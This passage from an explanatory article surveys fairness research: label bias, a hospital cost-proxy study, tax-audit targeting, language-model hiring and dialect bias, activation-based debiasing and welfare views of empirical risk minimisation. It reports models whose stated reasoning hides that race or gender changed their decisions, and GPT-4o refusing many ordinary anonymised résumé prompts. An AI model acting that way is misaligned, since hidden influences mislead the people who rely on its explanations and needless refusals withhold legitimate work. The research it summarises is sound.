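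The researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training and validation data. They left the other group's labels and all of the test data unchanged. The models had no fairness constraints and did not receive the protected attribute. In separate runs, the researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data instead of changing their labels. They trained each model ten times.

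The table gives the average equal opportunity gap for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. As described earlier, proxy strength runs from 0.5 (the features carry no information about the group) to 1.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, original data | Gap, 20% of labels flipped | Gap, all flipped | Gap, 80% of group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
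| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

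Flipping 20% of the labels widened the gap significantly in four of the eight pairs, all with proxy strengths of at least 0.89. Flipping all the labels widened it significantly in every pair except COMPAS and Folktables, which have the weakest proxies. Random forests and support vector machines gave broadly similar results on the tabular data.

### Why weak proxies spread the harm

Flipped labels can do a lot of damage even when the gap is small. A group-blind model can concentrate the errors on one group only to the extent that the other features reveal who belongs to it. In the lender's case, all the false defaults are in group 1, and they raise the overall recorded default rate by 5 percentage points. How the model divides this excess between the groups depends on how segregated the city is.

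| Share of each group living in its main district | Overestimate of risk, group 1 | Overestimate of risk, group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 80% | 6.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 99% | 9.8 points | 0.2 points |

The experiments show the same pattern. In Adult, where the other features reveal gender well, flipping all the high-income labels for women cut the share of high-earning women the model identified from 53% to 5%. The share for men barely changed, from 61% to 60%. In COMPAS, flipping the labels of Black defendants who had not reoffended cut the share of non-reoffenders the model identified from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants, whose labels had not changed. The gap between the groups shrank slightly, but the model became much worse for both.

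The support vector machine trained on the same COMPAS data did not correctly identify any non-reoffenders in either group. Its equal opportunity gap was therefore zero, and it was no more accurate than guessing.

Comparing datasets doesn't isolate the effect of proxy strength, since they also differ in outcome rates and group sizes. But the share of altered labels doesn't explain why the gap grew far more in Adult than in Folktables. Flipping all the disadvantaged group's positive labels changes about 4% of all labels in Adult with gender as the attribute, and about 6% in Folktables.

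Ceccon and colleagues also weakened the proxies within each of these two datasets by deleting the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time. As the proxies weakened, flipped labels affected the gap less. This is better evidence for the mechanism, although deleting features also removes information about the outcome.

### Missing people and wrong labels

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data had little effect on most gaps. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two pairs, from 0.08 to 0.21 for gender in Adult and from 0.01 to 0.06 for the chest X-rays. For marital status in Adult, the gap narrowed from 0.36 to 0.29. A plausible reason for the small effect in most pairs is that the features predict the outcome in similar ways for both groups, so a model can learn most of these relationships from one group.

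Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two problems. When they flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, leaving the whole group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairs than including it did. They conclude that adding people to a dataset without checking their labels can do more harm than good. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because in most of the six pairs the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation across the ten runs. The exception was marital status, where leaving out the unmarried and divorced narrowed the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The researchers also warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion, and suggest saving scarce, good-quality data on disadvantaged groups for testing models.

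The main limit of the experiments is the test data. Ceccon and colleagues call the test sets unbiased in the sense that they are random samples of the original datasets. In COMPAS, the original label comes from criminal records, which already reflect where police make arrests. The study therefore measures the effect of adding label bias to whatever bias was already there, and the gaps in the original data may be partly due to wrong labels. The artificial errors were also probably simpler than real ones. They ran in one direction and depended only on a person's group and true label, whereas a real police force might miss more offences in some streets than in others.

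To detect label bias without clean test data, Ceccon and colleagues propose measuring how much worse a model separates positives from negatives in the disadvantaged group. Flipping labels at random makes them harder to predict, and the measure rose as expected in nearly all the datasets, though barely in COMPAS. But a group whose outcomes are genuinely harder to predict could produce the same result. They accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

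### Health costs as a label for health needs

Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart if they have a second measure of the outcome. The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of American hospital software. Health systems used the software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software did not use race, but used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, so cost was the proxy label for need.

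The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software was nearly unbiased when judged by its own label. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But diagnoses and laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

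This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust and discrimination in medical care. In these circumstances, the more accurately a model predicts cost, the more it underestimates Black patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the software would have passed conventional validity checks, since cost is well measured and reliable.

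To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to any software in advance.

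As a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, but each on a different label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. This group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, but raised its share of all active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%.

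Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients and corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index combining predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the features and training process the same, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The paper concludes that label bias can be fixed without new fairness techniques if someone understands the field well enough to find a better label.

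The choice of features also matters when the label stays the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost from a synthetic version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer's team. One used 150 features, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size tested, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The researchers removed demographics and past costs together, so the comparison doesn't show which contributed more to the larger model's worse results.

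### Tax audits

In the hospital case, the label mismeasured need. A target can also be accurate but cover only part of what an organisation cares about, as in the American tax system. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They mainly used about 148 million returns for 2014. Because the IRS doesn't record race, they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the disparity.

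Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. Ordinary audit records contain results only for people the IRS chose to investigate, so they can't show who should have been selected. But the agency also audits a random sample of returns in detail for research. Elzayn and colleagues used these audits to simulate four selection rules, keeping the overall audit rate for credit claimants the same. Two rules used predictions from models trained on information available before an audit. The other two used the true amounts the random audits uncovered, to show what perfect prediction would do.

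| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target reversed the disparity. A rule aimed at overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, selects Black claimants more often than other claimants, while a rule aimed at all unreported tax selects them less often. The claimants with the most unreported tax are disproportionately non-Black, and they tend to understate their business income so heavily that they appear to qualify for the credit. Returns from Black claimants more often seem to break the rules on claiming children, which directly affect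 the credits.

The table also shows roughly how much the features add to the gap between the groups. For overclaimed credits, perfect prediction would leave a gap of 1.08 percentage points, and the trained model widens it to 1.75. The researchers suggest that features standing in for child custody or parental status may predict less well for Black claimants. For total unreported tax, the gap runs in the opposite direction, and the model widens it from 0.89 to 1.26 points.

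The actual selection method is confidential, so these models are only stand-ins for it. The one that predicts overclaimed credits produces audit rates close to the real ones, and public documents describe the main selection programme as looking for people who don't meet the credits' eligibility requirements. Whether the resulting disparity counts as label bias depends on what audits are for. Overclaimed credits are the right target if the aim is to protect the credits from improper claims, but a poor proxy label if it is to recover unpaid tax. Targeting unpaid tax instead would mean fewer checks on children's eligibility and more audits of business income, which cost more but would uncover more unpaid tax.

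## Do language models act on names and other identity cues?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, begin with ERM on a huge scale. In pretraining, the features are the words so far in a passage and the label is the next word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Over *n* words of training text, the average is

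$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A language model's loss on a word is 0.11 if it gave the right word a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70% of passages that begin in a certain way continue with "she", the model minimises its loss by giving "she" a probability of 70%. A name at the top of a résumé is therefore a feature like a postcode. If the training text describes people with that name differently, using the name lowers the loss.

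Developers then train the model further. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows the later stages in OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. Supervised fine-tuning is still ERM, but on about 2.1 million example instructions and responses chosen to show how the model should behave. The next stage trains the model to prefer one answer over another, and the last rewards answers that a program can check. Employers mostly use models that have been through such stages, so a test of a finished model can't show what minimising average loss did on its own.

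### Salary estimates for identical careers

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve listed the same jobs, qualifications and skills, but they differed in name and title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. For example, a male version might call the candidate "decisive" and a female version "empathetic".

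Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions had the higher mean estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female mean, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The difference kept the same direction under all 48 ways of analysing the data that the researchers tried. Describing the recruiter as trained in fairness had little effect. When the models were given the entire profile, it significantly changed the gap only for GPT-3.5, narrowing it by $321. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

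Because the name and the wording changed together, either could have caused the gap. To separate their effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and gave some versions a male identity header (name, title and pronouns) with female-coded wording, and others the reverse. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary, as a percentage of the mean for the original female versions.

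| Model | Male header, ordinary recruiter | Male-coded wording, ordinary recruiter | Male header, senior expert | Male-coded wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | 1.03 | −0.19 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 0.47 | 2.85 |

All eight wording effects are statistically significant, but of the header effects, only the four above 1% are. In those four cases, the header accounts for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The wording is a proxy for gender, but it may also carry other information, since some male versions contained phrases such as "business leader" that could describe relevant experience. A title and a pronoun carry no information about someone's work, so the header effects are clearer evidence that a model used gender itself.

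The salary gap may be different in newer models, since several of these are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and the crossed experiment left it out because OpenAI had retired it. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024.

### Interview decisions with realistic details

Studies of interview decisions mostly find gaps in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race and gender. In a simple set-up, telling the models not to discriminate worked well, and the gaps were about 2 percentage points or less.

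The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The prompts kept the same warnings against discrimination, but differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

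Gaps of a similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity taken from the careers page of Meta, one of the companies used, so those phrases were probably not the main cause. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt called for the top 10%. The written reasoning did not help detect the problem, because Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned race or gender for none of the 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal flipped its decision.

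Removing names didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a white one. Models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. This is the redundant encoding described earlier, but in ordinary text instead of data columns. A college can also signal prestige or other things, but a further experiment suggests that race mattered.

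### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

That experiment changed the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing text. Earlier research had found that models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find the direction for race at a given layer, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios and averaged the activations for each racial group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescaled the resulting vector to length 1. They found the gender direction the same way.

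Let **u** be such a direction and **v** the activation for a new piece of text. The product ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ measures how far **v** lies along the direction. The target *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. For a single direction, the correction is

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \big(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}\rangle - b\big)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose the average position is 3 for scenarios with white candidates and 1 for those with Black candidates, so the midpoint *b* is 2. The correction moves a résumé at 2.8 down to 2 and one at 1.1 up to 2, and leaves everything at right angles to **u** unchanged. The researchers subtracted one correction for race and another for gender at every word and every layer. They chose the midpoint over zero because setting the position to zero in early trials left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

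The method reduced the gaps in all four open models tested, typically to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is fairly good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. Researchers erase protected information from other kinds of model too, but any such method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial model through the internet doesn't have.

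### Why the direction varies

One reason results differ is the question put to the model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, about the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average, though the overall difference was under 3 cents on the dollar. The models and résumés were the same for both questions, so neither can explain the contrast between hiring and pay. The male salary premium that Keita and colleagues found therefore need not conflict with the female advantage in interviews.

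Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcorrect when a question carries an obvious risk of bias. Models might not correct salary figures in the same way, which would leave those figures closer to the pay gaps recorded in ordinary text, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Hiring bias also differs between older and newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job adverts. Each model gave yes-or-no answers on 24,024 matched pairs of candidates with distinctively Black and white names, and 13 of them were also tested for gender. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Every later model showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Most later models also favoured women, by up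 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

The evidence for a reversal over time is suggestive at best because it rests on a single model from 2023. The clean result for GPT-5.4-mini also comes from a short prompt with reasoning switched off, and Karvonen and Marks found that some models passed similar tests but failed when the prompt was more realistic.

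A study in Japan shows that the female advantage isn't limited to English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, rewrote 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and varied only the first name. Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gap was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B on its own. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. This worked because the name was the only cue, whereas deleting the header in the salary experiment would have left the gendered wording in place. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the prompts with names removed.

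These studies test only the cues that researchers thought to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for cues. One language model proposes features that might affect a decision and writes pairs of applications with and without each feature. The method flags a feature if it significantly changes the tested model's decisions but that model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

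Across seven models, the method rediscovered gaps of about 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring, mostly in favour of women and Black candidates. It also found cues that earlier manual work had not covered, including Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. In a loan task, a single added sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points. Religion appeared in the model's explanations for only 12% of the decisions that changed, so a lender who relied on those explanations could easily miss the effect.

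### Comparing models before and after later training

Researchers need to test the same model after pretraining and again after later training to find out which stage causes these gaps. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this for ten matched pairs of models, asking them to choose between two candidates in each of 177 occupations. The résumés stated gender, race and disability outright, so the study tested the protected attributes themselves rather than proxies. After later training, the advantages for female and Black candidates were each about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates was about two and a half times as large.

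However, the pretrained models hardly responded to qualifications either. Later training multiplied the weights on education, experience and skills by 3.4 to 4.5. In this kind of statistical model, all the weights grow when choices become less random, so much of the growth in the demographic effects may reflect the models learning to do the task. Relative to the weights on qualifications, the advantages for female and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

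Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made a similar comparison of ten model families with subtler cues, using names to signal race and gender and graduation year to signal age. Later training raised the callback rate for Black and female candidates by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and a few unusual models accounted for most of that. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the shift for race was close to zero. The penalty for older applicants grew more consistently. It rose in eight of the ten families, and the average increase across all ten was 3.6 points.

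After later training, qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in callbacks, up from 9.3%, while demographics explained 1.6%, up from 1.5%. This fits the view that later training mainly makes models better at the task. But later training also made the models agree more with one another. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, reaching 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. If many employers used such models, the same people could be rejected nearly everywhere.

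A pretrained model that can't follow hiring instructions has little chance to reveal the associations it learned by minimising average loss, so weak effects don't show that it learned few. Writing stories is a fairer test, since a pretrained model can do it by continuing a text. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the pretrained model already wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest. ERM fits the frequencies in its training text, which may differ from those in the labour market.

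Each later stage of training raised the odds of a female character further. In tests on 15 of the occupations, the odds were 2.3 times the pretrained model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.1 times after the final stage. Word counts in the training data would not have predicted this change, because the fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Later training does not necessarily change how groups rank against one another, however. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise shown in responses to prompts that combined a demographic group with an occupation. Training on instructions generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same.

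### Dialect as a proxy for race

Models respond differently to dialect than to names and colleges. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues compared how models responded to explicit mentions of African Americans and to text in African American English that didn't mention race. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), explicit mentions produced comparatively positive stereotypes, while the dialect alone produced negative ones. The contrast was greatest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This training may have taught models to respond carefully to the topic of race without changing what they associated with its proxies.

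Both stages of training could contribute to bias against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the dialect appears in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. With so little text in the dialect, a model can predict it badly with almost no effect on the average loss. Some developers also use reward models to score possible answers during later training, and these models often gave lower scores to text close to African American English.

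The problem persists in models newer than those in the 2024 study. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) asked models to associate character traits with tweets that had the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English. The models showed bias even without a dialect label, and more bias with one. Extra training to make models treat both versions alike reduced the average disparity for some traits when they judged one tweet at a time. The improvement was inconsistent when they compared two tweets side by side, which is closer to how an employer chooses between applicants.

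## Is minimising average error a way of maximising welfare?

ERM ranks models by their average error on the training examples. When the examples are people, such as borrowers in a lender's records, minimising this average resembles the aim of utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever receives it. If people benefit from correct predictions about them, a model that makes fewer errors should do more good, and the case for ERM would be moral as well as statistical.

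### Accuracy as a sum of benefits

Economists rank outcomes with a social welfare function, a rule that combines the utilities of individuals into one score for society. A person's utility is how good or bad the outcome is for them. A common type of function multiplies each person's utility *uᵢ* by a welfare weight *wᵢ*, which expresses how much that person's utility matters, and takes the average:

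$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i$$

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) shows that accuracy, the share of people a model predicts correctly, is a function of this type. If every weight is 1, and utility is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, *W* equals accuracy. Maximising accuracy therefore maximises total utility under five assumptions: people benefit from correct predictions, they all benefit equally, the only outcomes are correct and incorrect predictions, the prediction is the decision, and everyone has the same welfare weight.

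Other losses can be interpreted in terms of welfare in a similar way. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes mean squared loss as the objective of a utilitarian designer who treats each person's squared error as the harm to that person.

The assumptions are fairly reasonable in some settings. A patient who wants to know whether a lump is cancerous benefits from the right answer, whatever that answer is. Since a model is rarely right about everyone, Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a scarce resource that the choice of model allocates. Better training methods and more flexible models increase the number of people who get correct predictions, but they don't determine who those people should be.

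### What a loan applicant wants

The assumptions fit lending badly, because an applicant wants the loan, not a correct prediction. Suppose the lender offers loans of $8,500 and earns $1,500 in interest from each borrower who repays. Suppose borrowers who repay are $4,000 better off, perhaps because they bought a van for work, and those who default are $6,000 worse off.

| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
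|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Applicant's gain | $4,000 | −$6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lender's profit | $1,500 | −$8,500 | $0 | $0 |

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) describes how decisions affect people using four values, one for each combination of decision and outcome. In lending, using accuracy to measure welfare would mean that a person who would have defaulted gains as much from a refusal as a reliable borrower gains from a loan. It would also mean that wrongly approving someone is as bad as wrongly refusing someone.

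The three rows lead to different decisions. A model that maximises accuracy approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Applicants gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 60%, but the lender profits only above 85%, which matches the 15% default cutoff in the earlier district example. If both parties' dollars count equally, the cutoff is 72.5%. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying would gain $2,000 on average, but the lender refuses because it would lose $500 on average. At 55%, the model that maximises accuracy would approve a loan that costs the applicant $500 and the lender $3,000 on average.

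Applicants don't all benefit equally from a loan. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) models the benefit as the estimated return on the money minus the interest, and sets it to zero for anyone the lender refuses. The formula uses the size and length of the loan and the applicant's credit score, but not whether the model predicted repayment correctly.

ERM also gives equal weight only to the examples in its training data, not to everyone the decisions affect. The lender's records cover only past borrowers, so the people it refused have a weight of zero. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) notes how closely ERM matches average utilitarianism and warns that over-represented groups can dominate the result. If a group makes up half of all applicants but a tenth of past borrowers, each of its members in effect has one ninth of the weight of an applicant outside the group.

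### Separating predictions from decisions

Lenders usually estimate a probability and then apply a cutoff to make a decision. This gives defenders of accuracy their best reply, which is that ERM only has to supply good probabilities, and people can apply their values when they choose the cutoff.

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, argue that people want accurate predictions because they want to maximise utility. In their mortgage example, defaults are costly for the bank and devastating for home buyers, so predicting them better should help both. One of their designs trains a model purely for accuracy, then uses its predictions to choose the loans that maximise a social welfare function. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) also separates prediction from decision, assessing whether the prediction errors are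 justly distributed and whether the resulting decisions are.

The mathematics of squared loss gives this reply some support. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 1 − *c* and a wrong approval costs *c*, which makes *c* the best cutoff for approval. A borrower who would repay and has a score of *f* suffers a wrong refusal at every cutoff above *f*. Adding up the costs over all those cutoffs gives

$$\int_f^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-f)^2}{2}$$

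which is half the squared loss. The same calculation for a defaulter gives *f*²/2, again half the squared loss. A model with a lower squared loss therefore leads to better decisions on average across all possible cutoffs. But a lender uses only one cutoff, and a model can have a lower average loss and still do worse there. The best possible predictor is the exception, as it gives the best decisions at every cutoff.

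If the harms a cutoff would cause are known in advance, training can take them into account. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) weights the loss by the decision-maker's utilities, so that the model's predictions reflect each option's expected utility and the decision-maker can choose the option with the highest.

A repayment model, however accurate, doesn't measure how much good a loan would do. That depends on how the applicant's life with the loan would compare with their life without it, which is a causal question. Two people with the same chance of repaying may benefit very differently. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that decisions can also change the outcome a model is meant to predict. A high interest rate, for example, could itself make default more likely. They accept that researchers could develop prediction and policy separately and combine them later, but they doubt that this will be enough.

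### Whose utility the loss measures

If the loss measures anyone's utility in these cases, it is mostly the decision-maker's. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) uses the term "decision maker's utility" for the quantity that a prediction-based system maximises, and treats the choice of how to measure it as a value judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simple version for a bank. If an applicant asks for a loan of size *s* at interest rate *z* and repays with probability *p*, the bank's expected utility is

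$$p\,z\,s - (1-p)\,s$$

and a bank interested only in profit lends whenever this is positive. The applicant's own gain appears nowhere in the formula.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish the variable that the decision-maker cares about, which they call "merit", from the one that the affected person cares about, which they call the outcome. They note that a model typically learns to predict merit. In hiring, merit might be productivity and the outcome might be income. In bail decisions, merit concerns reoffending and the outcome is time in jail.

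One of their examples, applied to hiring, shows how better prediction can leave people worse off. An employer knows only which of two groups each applicant belongs to. Enough people in both groups are productive to make hiring everyone profitable, so the employer hires them all. With a model that makes no errors, the employer would hire only the productive applicants. The rest would lose jobs they would otherwise have had, and no applicant would gain.

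Kasy and Abebe also estimated how perfect prediction would affect defendants in the COMPAS data. They gave the highest score, 10, to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest, 1, to everyone else. Estimated average jail time rose from 43.6 to 56.7 days overall, from 53.0 to 65.9 days for Black defendants, and from 29.5 to 42.9 days for white defendants.

These estimates rest on a strong assumption, which Kasy and Abebe acknowledge, that the scores are unrelated to anything else that affects jail time among defendants with the same recorded features. Some of the increase probably also comes from using the maximum score, since the share of defendants with a score above 4 hardly changed. Jail time also doesn't measure any benefit to people who would otherwise have become victims of crime, so the estimates are evidence about defendants' interests and not about total welfare.

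Some newer methods model the two interests separately. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) gives the people subject to a decision their own utility function, on the grounds that prediction metrics can obscure how decisions affect them.

### When some people need accuracy more

Accuracy can be a poor measure of welfare even if everyone wants a correct prediction. Suppose 90 people each gain 1 from a correct prediction and another ten each gain 12, perhaps because they have a disease that is dangerous if doctors miss it. The more accurate of two models can then produce less total welfare.

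| | Correct among the 90 | Correct among the ten | Accuracy | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90 |
| Model B | 72 | 10 | 82% | 192 |

If the loss is 1 for each error, ERM picks model A. Model B makes 18 more errors among the 90, which loses 18 in benefit, but its correct predictions for the ten add 120. Model A would produce more benefit only if each of the ten gained less than 1.8. ERM would pick model B if each person's loss were multiplied by what they stand to gain, so the difficulty is finding out what those gains are.

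Asking people how much they value a correct prediction doesn't work well, according to *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026). Everyone has a reason to report the highest possible value, because a larger weight makes the model more likely to get their own case right. If all the reports are the same, training again maximises plain accuracy.

Their solution is an auction among the people in the training data. Each person bids for a correct prediction, and the bids become the weights in the loss. The researchers prove that, for common losses, raising a bid never turns that person's correct prediction into a wrong one. People pay only if the model is right about them, and they pay the smallest bid that would have secured the correct prediction, which is zero if the model would have been right anyway. Under these rules, nobody can gain by bidding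 dishonestly. For common linear models, the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit as the dataset grows.

Sadi and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy and welfare on census data from New Jersey, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had no data on how much people valued a correct prediction, so they simulated it in two ways:

- **By working hours.** The value was 1 for people who worked less than 40 hours a week, 2 for those who worked exactly 40, and a higher number for those who worked more. Using these values as weights raised welfare by up to 5%, with relatively little loss of accuracy.
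- **By income.** The value was higher for people who earned more than $50,000. The gaps were much larger, with welfare 23% higher and accuracy 21% lower. The model became right about more high earners and fewer low earners.

The results show that the size of the gap depends heavily on how values vary, but they don't show how much welfare ordinary training loses in practice. The researchers also acknowledge that in a real auction, poorer people may be unable to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them.

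Improving welfare doesn't always require giving up accuracy. In another of their examples, people fall along a line, and in the middle third each person is equally likely to have either label. Any cutoff within that third gives the same accuracy, 83%. But if a correct prediction is worth 3 to people with one label and 1 to people with the other, average welfare ranges from 1.50 to 1.83 depending on the cutoff.

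### Working backwards to the welfare weights

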